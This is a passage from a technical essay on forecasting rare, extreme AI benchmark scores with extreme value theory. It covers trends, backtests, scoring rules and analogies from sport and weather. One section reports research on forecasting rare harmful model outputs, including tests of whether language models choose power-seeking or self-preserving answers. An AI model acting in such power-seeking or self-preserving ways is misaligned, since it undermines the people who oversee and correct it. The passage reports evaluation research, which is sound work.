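The dates of the exceedances do reveal the drift. Bücher and Jennessen (2022), in *Statistics for Heteroscedastic Time Series Extremes*, study a model in which the chance of exceeding a high level at time $s$ is a fixed tail probability multiplied by a function $c(s)$. A test of whether $c$ is constant uses $\hat C(s)$, the share of all $k$ exceedances that occur in the first fraction $s$ of the sample. Without drift, $\hat C(s)$ should be close to $s$, and the test statistic is the largest value of $\sqrt{k}\,|\hat C(s) - s|$.

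In the example, 9 of the 40 exceedances come from the first half of the models, so the statistic is $\sqrt{40} \times |0.225 - 0.5| = 1.74$. This exceeds 1.36, the 5% critical value for independent observations, so the test detects the drift. The result is less certain if the models are related. If the exceedances came from eight families of five, each family released together, the sample would contain only eight independent events and the comparable figure would be $\sqrt{8} \times 0.275 = 0.78$, below the critical value. Bücher and Jennessen show that dependence over time invalidates the usual critical values, and they use a bootstrap instead.

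### Letting the tail depend on date or compute

The remedy is to let the tail's parameters depend on a covariate $z$, such as a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). Davison and Smith did this for the scale and shape in their 1990 paper, and later authors let the threshold move as well, as *Extreme value methods for estimating rare events in Utopia* (2023) recounts. A simple version is

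$$u(z) = a_0 + a_1 z, \qquad \log\sigma(z) = b_0 + b_1 z, \qquad \xi \text{ constant},$$

$$p(x \mid z) = \zeta\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{x-u(z)}{\sigma(z)}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The forecaster first chooses the line $u(z)$ so that the same share $\zeta$ of models, say a tenth, exceeds it at every $z$. Quantile regression fits this line by minimising the pinball loss, which for a top-tenth line weights a score above the line nine times as heavily as one the same distance below. The forecaster then fits the scale and shape to the excesses over the line. *Modelling non-stationary extremes of storm severity* (2020) calls quantile regression an obvious choice but reports that a constant exceedance rate might not give the best balance between bias and variance.

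Alternatively, the threshold can stay at 80% while the exceedance rate changes, for example as $\text{logit}\,\zeta(z) = r_0 + r_1 z$. *Non-stationary time series attribution for heatwaves over Europe* (2026) points out that a model is inconsistent if only the scale changes while the threshold and the rate both stay fixed, because the rate and the excesses describe the same changing distribution.

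With a constant scale, moving the threshold is equivalent to changing the rate only if the shape is 0. With a shape of −0.2, moving the whole tail up by 0.5 logits raises the share of models above 80% from 10% to 26% and the endpoint from 97.8% to 98.6%. The chance that at least one of the next hundred models reaches 95% is then 42%. If the share rises to 26% but the excesses over 80% keep their old distribution, the endpoint stays at 97.8% and the chance is only 13%. So the forecaster has to check whether newer exceedances are larger as well as more frequent.

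The formula for the scale has a less obvious problem. Raising the threshold by $d$ changes the scale from $\sigma(z)$ to $\sigma(z) + \xi d$, and if the logarithm of the first is a straight line in $z$, the logarithm of the second is not (unless $\xi$ or the trend is zero). The model therefore depends on the threshold that the analyst happened to pick. Gyarmati-Szabó, Bogachev and Chen (2016), in *Nonstationary POT modelling of air pollution concentrations*, solve this with

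$$\sigma_u(z) = \big(\alpha(z) + u\,\beta(z)\big)e^{\gamma(z)}, \qquad \xi(z) = \beta(z)\,e^{\gamma(z)},$$

which keeps the same form at every threshold. It fitted and forecast roadside pollution in Leeds better than the log-linear model, but with one covariate it needs eight coefficients instead of six. For benchmark scores, a constant scale or one that is linear in $z$ is a cheaper solution.

### Forecasting the covariate as well

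A tail that depends on $z$ gives a forecast only after someone supplies the $z$ of future models. For $m$ new models with covariates $z_1,\dots,z_m$, the target becomes

$$1 - E\left[\prod_{j=1}^{m}\big(1-p(x \mid z_j)\big)\right],$$

where the average is over the uncertain covariates and trends. Gyarmati-Szabó and colleagues average over traffic and weather in a similar way, using past values as a guide to their distribution. Weather recurs, so this works for pollution. Training compute keeps growing, and its past values would give a forecast for past models.

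Uncertainty about the drift raises the forecast chance of more extreme scores. If the shift is 0, 0.5 or 1.0 logits with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, the chance of a 95% score is 53%, close to the 51% for a shift known to be 0.5. The chance of a 98% score rises more, from 6.4% to 8.9%.

Release date is the easier covariate because every model has one and future dates don't need to be forecast. However, it combines all causes of progress, so the forecast assumes their combined pace will continue. Using compute instead isolates one cause, which helps if compute growth is about to change, but scores can also rise at fixed compute.

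### How many trends a few hundred models can support

According to *A penalised piecewise-linear model for non-stationary extreme value analysis* (2022), a covariate's effect is relatively easy to detect in the threshold, harder in the scale and hardest in the shape. A rough calculation for the 400-model example is consistent with this ranking. If the models were released evenly over two years, their release dates have a standard deviation of 0.58 years, and 40 independent exceedances give a basic standard error of $1/(0.58\sqrt{40}) = 0.27$ per year.

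| Trend in | Standard error per year |
| --- | --- |
| Threshold | 0.11 logits |
| Logarithm of the scale | 0.27 |
| Shape | 0.27 |

The sample is large enough to show a threshold drift of 0.5 logits a year, which is more than four standard errors, but it can barely estimate the trends in scale and shape. Models released in the year after the sample ends are on average 1.5 years from its midpoint. At that distance, an error of one standard error in the threshold's trend changes the chance that one model passes 95% by a factor of 1.5. The same error in the scale's trend multiplies the chance by 3.7 or divides it by 7. An error of one standard error in the shape's trend turns a shape of 0 into +0.41, twice the heaviest shape in the example. Detecting a 20% yearly change in the scale at two standard errors would take about 360 exceedances.

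A few hundred models are therefore enough to estimate one linear trend in the threshold, with the scale and shape held constant. If the 40 exceedances come from eight families of models released together, even that trend has a standard error of about 0.25, so a true drift of 0.5 would be barely detectable.

Statisticians in other fields keep the shape constant for the same reason. *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (2025) considers a time-varying shape unrealistic because even a constant shape is hard to estimate. Some hydrologists doubt that trends are worth fitting at all. *Stationarity is undead* (2015) argues that the uncertainty added by a more complex model can hinder its use. Short records can also hide a real trend. In the simulated atmosphere of *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate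 Complexity Model*, the best fit to 100 yearly maxima had no trend, although longer records showed one. These warnings apply to trends in the scale and shape of a benchmark's tail, but they are a poor reason to leave out the threshold's trend, because there is ample outside evidence that models improve.

### A worked case from swimming

Elite swimming resembles a leaderboard in that times improve, records fall, and new technology sometimes causes a jump. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking, and other Properties, of Elite Swimmers using Extreme Value Theory*, fitted generalised Pareto tails to the 200 fastest swimmers in each of 34 events between 2001 and 2018. They tried trends in the scale and found none was needed. Swims that beat the threshold became more frequent, but the distribution of their margins did not change. The fastest possible time in each event therefore stayed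 fixed.

Part of the increase in frequency came from the database's wider coverage rather than from improvement. The database covered only important competitions in its early years and all high-level ones later. A leaderboard that lists more models each year, or different kinds of models, has the same problem.

Full-body swimsuits, which the sport's governing body allowed in 2008 and 2009, caused a sudden improvement in swimming times that no smooth trend could capture. Spearing and colleagues added a separate effect for each year, which improved the fit considerably. They could do this because they knew when the suits were in use. A forecaster in 2007 would have had no data on the suits, just as a forecaster of AI scores has no data on a training method that has not yet appeared.

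Sharing information between events made the estimates much more precise. The final model needed about 11 parameters, compared with 204 for separate fits. It used one shape for all events, estimated as −0.147 with a 95% interval from −0.152 to −0.143. A separate fit to the women's 50-metre freestyle gave a shape of 0.000 with an interval from −0.173 to 0.013. The pooled interval is probably too narrow, because it treats one person's times in different events as independent. Pooling benchmarks could also make estimates more precise, but the intervals could again be too narrow, because the same AI models appear on all the benchmarks.

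The Poisson formula for the best score in a batch still works when the exceedance rate changes over time. Spearing and colleagues use it to calculate the chance that a record is broken by a given date, replacing the fixed mean $\lambda$ with the expected number of exceedances by that date. For AI models, that number also grows if developers release more models per year.

### Boundaries that depend on training compute

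The main alternative to a tail fit avoids extrapolating beyond the observed scores. Zhang and colleagues estimate the score that 98% of models stay below, given the compute used to train their base model. For $z = \log_{10}(\text{compute})$, their boundary is

$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1+e^{-(a+bz)}}, \qquad b \ge 0,$$

an S-shaped curve that rises from $y_0$ to a ceiling of $y_0 + L$. They fit it with a smoothed pinball loss that charges 49 times as much for a score above the curve as for one below.

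A percentile is less sensitive to outliers than a maximum and, unlike a maximum, does not grow with the number of models tried. One of the outliers, a fine-tune of the small model Llama-3.2-1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The next-best model with the same base scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not establish why the outlier scored so much higher.

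To test the boundaries over time, they divided the models on the newer Hugging Face leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted each curve to one period and checked it on the next, which gave three forward splits for each of six benchmarks. The calibration error is the gap between 98% and the share of models that fell below the curve.

| Type of boundary | Average error, same period | Average error, next period |
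| --- | --- | --- |
| One constant for all models | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| A constant for each range of compute | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Sigmoid | 1.8% | 2.2% |

The sigmoid did best on later models, but its average error of 2.2 points is large for a boundary meant to leave 2% of models above it. If the boundary is too high, the error is at most 2 points, because the share of models above it cannot fall below zero. An average of 2.2 therefore means that in some cases more than 4% of new models were above the boundary. That is accurate enough for planning a training budget, but a forecast of rare scores would be wrong by a factor of two.

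On four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and the science test GPQA, the error stayed within 2 points in every split. On the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, too many newer models scored above the old boundary in the first split, and the boundary kept rising, mainly for models with the most compute. When Zhang and colleagues tested further models released up to March 2026, the old boundaries still lay above the best new scores on most tasks, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics.

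A second model, which uses the number of parameters and the release date, shows how far scores can drift without larger models. For models with 13 billion parameters, the fitted 98th percentile on the MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, a rise of 6.2 logits. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, or 1.8 logits. A trend estimated on one benchmark may therefore be badly wrong for another, and a forecast based on compute or size also needs a term for date. Zhang and colleagues say that a new kind of training recipe would show up as too many models above the boundary, and that the boundary should then be refitted, but this detects a jump only after it has happened.

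The method does not extrapolate in score or compute, because the 98th percentile lies within the observed scores and the tests cover only levels of compute that appear in both periods. If the boundary is as accurate as stated, about two in a group of a hundred new models should exceed it, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will. The curve does not estimate how far above the boundary those models will score.

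A generalised Pareto tail could supply the missing distribution of scores above the boundary, with the boundary as its moving threshold $u(z)$. Seven thousand models would leave about 140 exceedances, which would give a standard error of 0.08 on a shape parameter near zero if they were independent. They are not independent, because many models share a base. In the last period alone, 197 models were based on Llama-3-8B.

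### Missing compute figures

Forecasts based on compute often lack the data they need for the most capable models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record for 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Costa measured capability by the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon.

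The gaps depend largely on whether a system's weights are open. All 35 systems with openly available weights had compute estimates and none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon and 19 lacked a compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Filling the gaps with averages from the other systems would therefore apply a relation from older or open models to the newest closed ones. Costa's sample doesn't include every system, and other capability measures cover some of the open ones, but a forecaster interested in flagships will usually have to use release date.

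### Linking versions of a benchmark

Even a trend in date requires scores on a constant scale, and benchmarks change. To join an old version to a new one, the forecaster can fit

$$g(\text{new score}) = \alpha + \beta\,g(\text{old score})$$

to systems tested on both, where $g$ is the logit or another transformation. If $\beta = 1$, the new version is uniformly easier or harder, and adding a constant is enough. Any other slope stretches or compresses the scale. For a tail, this multiplies every excess by $\beta$, so the scale parameter changes while the shape stays the same.

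Costa compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon on seven systems, using logarithms, and found a slope of 1.21 with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. In the 400-model example, if the old version gave a mean excess of 0.40 and the threshold and target are already in the new version's units, a slope of 1.2 raises the mean excess to 0.48 and the chance of a 95% score from 18% to 32%. The limits of Costa's interval would give chances of 20% and 46%.

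The slope can also depend on the transformation. For six systems tested on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, it was 0.98 with logits, 1.31 with raw percentages and 1.98 with logarithms of the scores. On the logit scale the harder test looks like a simple shift, which suits the method used here, but the slope's interval runs from 0.79 to 1.16. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning, so the two tests may not measure quite the same ability.

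Six or seven shared systems are too few. Costa calculates that they can reliably detect only departures of about 25% from a slope of 1, and that detecting a departure of 10% would take 23 to 31. Fewer would be needed if the shared systems covered the whole range of old scores. The fits also treat the old scores as free of error, which tends to make slopes too low. For a tail forecast, some shared systems have to be above the threshold, because a line fitted to middling systems gives little information about the top of the scale. A latent ability scale links many benchmarks at once, but it also depends on shared systems.

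## Testing the forecast on models it has not seen

The choices of population, score scale, threshold, family rule and trend can each change a forecast severalfold, and a good fit to past scores doesn't show which choices were right. A backtest gives better evidence. The forecaster makes a forecast using only the scores available at some earlier date, then compares it with the scores of later models.

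### Running a backtest

1. Choose a freeze date and collect the scores as they stood on it, leaving out later corrections, reruns and late additions to the leaderboard.
2. Write down the score scale, the threshold rule, the rule for grouping models into families, and any trend, before looking at later scores.
3. State the target: the benchmark version, the protocol, the kind and number of future models, and several score levels, such as 90%, 95% and 98%.
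4. Record the forecast for each level, along with the forecasts of simpler methods.
5. Once the stated number of models has arrived, score every forecast on all of them, including the weak ones.
6. Move the freeze date forward and repeat with the same rules.

Fixing the forecasting rules in advance is difficult when the later scores are already public. Someone who knows that the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 79% to 97% during 2026 would struggle to choose a trend for that benchmark impartially. Choosing the rules on some benchmarks and testing them on others helps, although many of the same models appear in both groups. Publishing a forecast today and scoring it next year avoids the problem.

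### Baselines to beat

The observed frequency is the simplest baseline, but it gives zero probability to any score above the record. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) reject it for that reason in *Beyond the record*, a study of weather forecasts. A usable version assumes, before seeing any results, that all pass rates are equally likely. If none of 400 models has passed a score, the chance that at least one of the next hundred will is then 100/501, or about 20%.

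An exponential tail is a generalised Pareto tail with the shape fixed at zero, so if the generalised Pareto fit doesn't forecast better than the exponential, estimating the shape hasn't helped. Comparing the generalised Pareto fit with a normal distribution fitted to all the logits tests whether fitting only the top scores helps.

The last baseline is a plain trend. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of frontier models only. When the curve's input is release date, a frontier model is one that no earlier model outscored. The paper backtests such curves on the six benchmarks of the newer Hugging Face leaderboard. To turn a trend into a probability, the forecaster adds the spread of the trend's past errors to its prediction.

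For the 400-model example on the logit scale, without drift and with no score yet above 95%, the methods give:

| Method | Chance that at least one of the next 100 passes 95% | The same for 98% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed frequency, adjusted | 20% | 20% |
| Exponential tail | 18% | 1.9% |
| Normal distribution of logits | 14% | 0.3% |
| Plain trend | 19% | 0.06% |
| Generalised Pareto, averaged over nine fits | 19% | 3.8% |

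The normal distribution has a mean of 0.2 logits and a standard deviation of 0.925 logits, which puts a tenth of models above 80%. The trend is invented, with a predicted best score of 93% and a typical error of 0.4 logits. The methods give nearly the same probability of a score above 95%, so results at that level can hardly show which method is more accurate. Their probabilities of a score above 98% differ by a factor of more than 300, but successes would be rare in a test at that level.

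### Scores for rare events

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, is proper, where $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2,$$

which is lowest at $p = q$.

The Brier score is not very sensitive to errors in small probabilities. If the true probability is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% raises the expected Brier score by less than 1%. The same error raises the expected logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, by 25%. The logarithmic score is also infinite when an event occurs that was forecast to have zero probability.

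Both scores use only whether a model passed, which wastes data. Suppose the exponential tail in the table is exactly right. Its average Brier score for the 95% target would take about 1,500 batches of a hundred models to beat the normal distribution's by two standard errors. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score also uses how far each model got. For a model with score $x$ and a forecast distribution $F$, it is

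$$\int_u^\infty \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}$ is 1 if $x \le z$ and 0 otherwise. Every score below the threshold $u$ counts as if it were exactly $u$. A forecast that puts too much probability above the threshold therefore still pays for it when a model scores badly.

### Why the surprises alone are a poor test

Scoring forecasts only on the benchmarks where a surprising result occurred can favour forecasters who overestimate the chance of rare events. Suppose that each of 50 benchmarks has a 4% chance that the next batch of models passes 95%, and that this happens on two of them. One forecaster gave 4% every time and another gave 90%. On those two benchmarks, their average Brier scores are 0.92 and 0.01 respectively, where lower is better. Over all 50 benchmarks, the averages are 0.04 and 0.78.

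*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes the score improper. If only extreme outcomes count, the best strategy is to forecast an extreme outcome with certainty, however unlikely it is. The threshold-weighted score avoids this because its weight is inside the integral and doesn't depend on the outcome. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) provides similar scores for single-number forecasts, such as a predicted top benchmark score.

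The problem affects real comparisons. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports the error on record-breaking cases alone, while noting that this common measure isn't proper. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared AI weather models with a leading physics-based system on the weather of 2022. In 28 cases, the temperature was more than two local standard deviations above the old record. For heat that extreme, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a 60.9% better threshold-weighted score than the physics-based system across all cases, but a 17.9% worse ordinary ranked probability score on the 28 record cases alone. The physics-based system had forecast such heat 8.3 times as often as it occurred, which helped it in the few cases when the heat did occur.

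A good score over all cases also doesn't necessarily mean that a forecast predicts records well. With the threshold set at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record fell. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but a different one from predicting the records that do occur. A benchmark backtest should include both the score over all models and how much of it comes from models above the threshold.

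### Checking the tail's frequency and size separately

Average scores also have a blind spot. A forecast can match the true distribution up to a very high score and have the wrong tail beyond it, at almost no cost in its expected score. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, cite a proof that no proper score can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, and they show that combining several scores doesn't help. They propose two checks that match the split between exceedance rate and excess:

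- The occurrence ratio divides the share of outcomes above a level by the average forecast probability of exceeding it. It should approach 1 as the level rises.
- The severity check asks whether the later excesses fit the forecast tail, using the same evenly spread probabilities as the Anderson–Darling test.

A forecast can pass one check and fail the other. In the earlier example of four steadily improving batches, the pooled fit predicts 10 exceedances among the next hundred models, but the continued trend produces 38. The occurrence ratio is therefore 3.8, even though the sizes of the excesses appear to match the forecast exactly.

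Allen and colleagues construct the opposite failure. Outcomes have exponential tails whose lengths vary from case to case, and the forecaster draws each length from the right distribution but without regard to the case. The predicted frequency of outcomes above any level is right on average, but the forecasts are too low in the cases that produce extremes. A forecaster who expects the longest tails from the wrong model families would make this mistake. Allen and colleagues prove that if every later model gets the same forecast, an occurrence ratio that approaches 1 at ever higher levels is enough.

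With 10 expected exceedances, the occurrence ratio has a standard error of about 0.3 if the models are independent and about 0.7 if exceedances come in families of five. One batch can therefore reveal a large drift but not a modest error.

### Betting against the fitted tail

A martingale test checks extrapolation without later data. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (De Vilmarest and Wintenberger, 2025) presents the test, which was devised for a competition on extreme rainfall. Teams saw 4 runs of a climate model, each 165 years long, and had to estimate how often three events occurred across 50 runs. Two of the events never occurred in the 4 runs, and the third occurred once.

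For each candidate threshold, de Vilmarest and Wintenberger fitted an exponential tail and simulated a sample from it. They then paired the $K$ highest simulated values with the $K$ highest observed ones. An imaginary gambler works upwards through the pairs, betting on whether the next simulated value will be too high or too low. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each round multiplies it by

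$$1 + (g - 0.5)(\tilde Y - Y),$$

where $\tilde Y$ is the simulated value, $Y$ is the observed one, and the bet $g$ moves from 0.5 towards 0 or 1, depending on which direction has paid so far. If the tail extrapolates well, the gambler can't predict the sign of the next error, and the wealth is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its present value. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger look for the threshold that leaves the gambler poorest.

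Suppose the simulated values for the top three AI models are too low by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 logits. The gambler starts with 1, makes no bet in the first round, then gains 3% and 8.5%, and ends with 1.12. If the fit were right, the gambler's wealth would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so 1.12 is almost no evidence against the fit. With a constant error of 0.4 logits, reaching 20 would take at least 17 rounds.

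The method won the competition. For two of the events, it used thresholds that only about 120 of 240,900 days exceeded. For the other event, de Vilmarest and Wintenberger overrode the test because a plot of fitted against observed values looked poor. They estimated 0.12 occurrences per run, but the true figure was 0.24. The thresholds the test favoured would have given 0.26 or 0.22.

This result is encouraging, but it is a single case. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger say that the test depends strongly on $K$, which they arbitrarily set to 3, and that it lacks rigorous guarantees. The test also checks the tail against values that were used to fit it. For benchmark scores, it may help to choose between thresholds, but it can't replace a test on later models.

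### How many later models a test needs

If each new model has a one-in-100 chance of passing some score, the chance that none of $n$ independent models passes is $0.99^n$. This falls to 5% at $n = 298$, so a test of a one-in-100 forecast needs about 300 independent later models to have a 95% chance of including at least one that passes. The Vals AI leaderboard had only 84 models tested in one agent.

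One success is also weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy. Among 300 models, the expected number of successes is 3 if each model has a 1% chance and 6 if each has a 2% chance, but the ranges of likely counts overlap heavily. Distinguishing the two with 80% probability would take about 1,000 independent models. In the 400-model example, each model has only a 0.2% chance of scoring above 95%, so a 95% chance of at least one success would require about 1,500 models. With an extremal index of 0.5, the number of models needed for a given chance of a first success doubles.

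A more practical backtest forecasts scores that only a few percent of models exceed, and combines results from many benchmarks and freeze dates. Forecasters can also test the method on a smaller scale, for example by fitting the tail to 100 early models and forecasting the best score among the next 400. Success in these tests supports a more extreme forecast only if the tail keeps the same form at higher scores. Benchmarks that share models also provide fewer independent tests than the number of benchmarks.

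### Forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related forecast on far more data in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They studied whether a small safety test can predict the worst behaviour that a language model will show after release. They measure each query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model's answer to it shows a given unwanted behaviour. They then use a small set of queries to forecast the highest $p$ in a large set.

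They convert each $p$ to the score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries with a higher score, they assume that in the tail

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

which is an exponential tail, with shape zero. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the small set and extend it to the larger one. Their baseline is a normal distribution fitted to all the scores $\psi$, which they call the log-normal method because it makes $-\log p$ log-normal.

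In the main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries seeking harmful information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They calculated the probability that each of four Anthropic models would give one specific harmful answer. They then used sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

| Result | Exponential tail | Log-normal |
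| --- | --- | --- |
| Average absolute error in $\log_{10} p$ | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The errors correspond to factors of about 50 and 250. The tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. But many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

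The tail method's advantage over the log-normal was greater when forecasting how often queries exceed a fixed probability that no query in the small set had reached. The average log error was about 0.8 for the tail method and 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal. Modest errors in a high quantile led to very large errors in the forecast frequency of exceeding a fixed level, as also happens near a benchmark's endpoint.

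A second set of tests measured whether different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. The tail method's average log error for the worst case was 0.06 on individual questions, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. However, the two methods did about equally well on averages over random sets of questions.

These results support extrapolating from the top values instead of the whole distribution. They don't show that estimating the shape parameter would help, since Jones and colleagues fixed it at zero. The researchers also give no uncertainty estimates for their forecasts, and they note that a line through ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the small set. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast the worst of a set of unseen queries.

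The design used by Jones and colleagues has four advantages over a test on AI models. They sampled each query separately from the same prompt, so the queries are independent, whereas AI models share base models, data and methods. In the main test, they calculated each probability directly from the model, which gave a continuous measure without the ties, sampling error and ceiling of a 500-item benchmark. Their small and large sets came from one fixed distribution. They didn't study what happens when the distribution shifts, as it does with every generation of AI models. They could also repeat the test on many separate pairs of small and large sets, while AI models provide only one historical record.

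### Ultimate records in the 100 metres

Athletes resemble AI models more closely, since few are at the top and each produces related results. *Records in Athletics Through Extreme-Value Theory* (Einmahl and Magnus, 2008) uses the endpoint of a fitted tail to estimate the best possible result in each of 28 events "given today's state of the art". Einmahl and Magnus kept one personal best per athlete, which resembles keeping the best model in each family. Tilburg University announced their estimate for the men's 100 metres as 9.29 seconds.

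*Ultimate 100m world records through extreme-value theory* (2011) also used personal bests, set between January 1991 and June 2008, and estimated the limit at 9.51 seconds. A press release, reposted as *How Fast Can A Human Run The 100 Meter Sprint?* (2009), gives a more cautious 95% bound of 9.21 seconds. *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (Einmahl and He, 2025) extended the data to 2023 and used up to five annual bests per athlete.

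| Study | Fastest time in the data | Estimated limit | 95% bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Einmahl and Magnus | 9.78 s | 9.29 s | |
| *Ultimate 100m world records through extreme-value theory* | 9.72 s | 9.51 s | 9.21 s |
| Einmahl and He | 9.58 s | 9.56 s | 9.49 s |

Usain Bolt ran 9.58 seconds in 2009, after the data for the first two estimates ended. His time is consistent with both estimated limits because it is slower than each. This is a weak test, especially of the 9.29-second limit, since only a time below a limit could have contradicted it. Between the first and last estimates, the fastest time in the data fell by 0.20 seconds and the estimated limit rose by 0.27 seconds, so the estimated room for improvement shrank from 0.49 seconds to 0.02.

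A proper score can't be applied to the three limits, because none of them is a probability that someone will run a given time by a given date. They also assume current conditions, so a faster time after a change in equipment wouldn't count against them. An AI forecast that ignores progress has the same problem, because a higher score that resulted from progress wouldn't count against it.

*How exceptional was the Big Three era?* (2026), a study of tennis, observes that analyses of sport usually either treat an athlete's repeated results as independent or keep only the best one. Einmahl and He instead give each athlete a separate distribution. This reduces the estimated variance by about 35% compared with the usual formula, because differences between athletes no longer count as random error. The reduction applies only to questions about the athletes already in the sample. It wouldn't carry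 over to a forecast about new model families, because which families appear next is itself uncertain.

### Tests on scores across AI models

Searches of arXiv and the web in December 2026 found no published backtest of a generalised Pareto tail fitted to benchmark scores across AI models, though one may exist under other terms or inside a company. Zhang and colleagues use forward splits to test a 98th percentile within the range of observed scores, and Zhou's negative result concerns the outputs of individual models.

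Lourie, He and Cho come closest to a direct test in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025). They trained 1,024 versions of each of three models (a small language model, a text classifier and an image classifier) with randomly chosen hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). They argue that near the best settings, the expected error rises with the square of the distance from the optimum. The chance of coming within $d$ of the best possible score is then proportional to $d^{\gamma/2}$, where $\gamma$ is the effective number of hyperparameters. This is a generalised Pareto tail with shape $-2/\gamma$, to which they add normally distributed noise from random seeds.

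Lourie and colleagues fitted this tail to 48 runs of each model and compared its forecasts of the best score with all 1,024 runs. Confidence bands that assumed no form for the tail became uninformative for searches longer than 8 runs. The fitted tail gave useful bands beyond 48 runs, and these contained the true curve whenever the assumption-free bands did. The point forecasts improved little, because an unrepresentative sample skewed both methods' forecasts. They chose the thresholds by eye and show only one sample of 48 for each model.

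Their runs are independent draws from a fixed set of options for one architecture, so the results apply best to a developer tuning a single model. A backtest across developers could start with the thousands of models that Zhang and colleagues collected, but it would have to resample whole model families.
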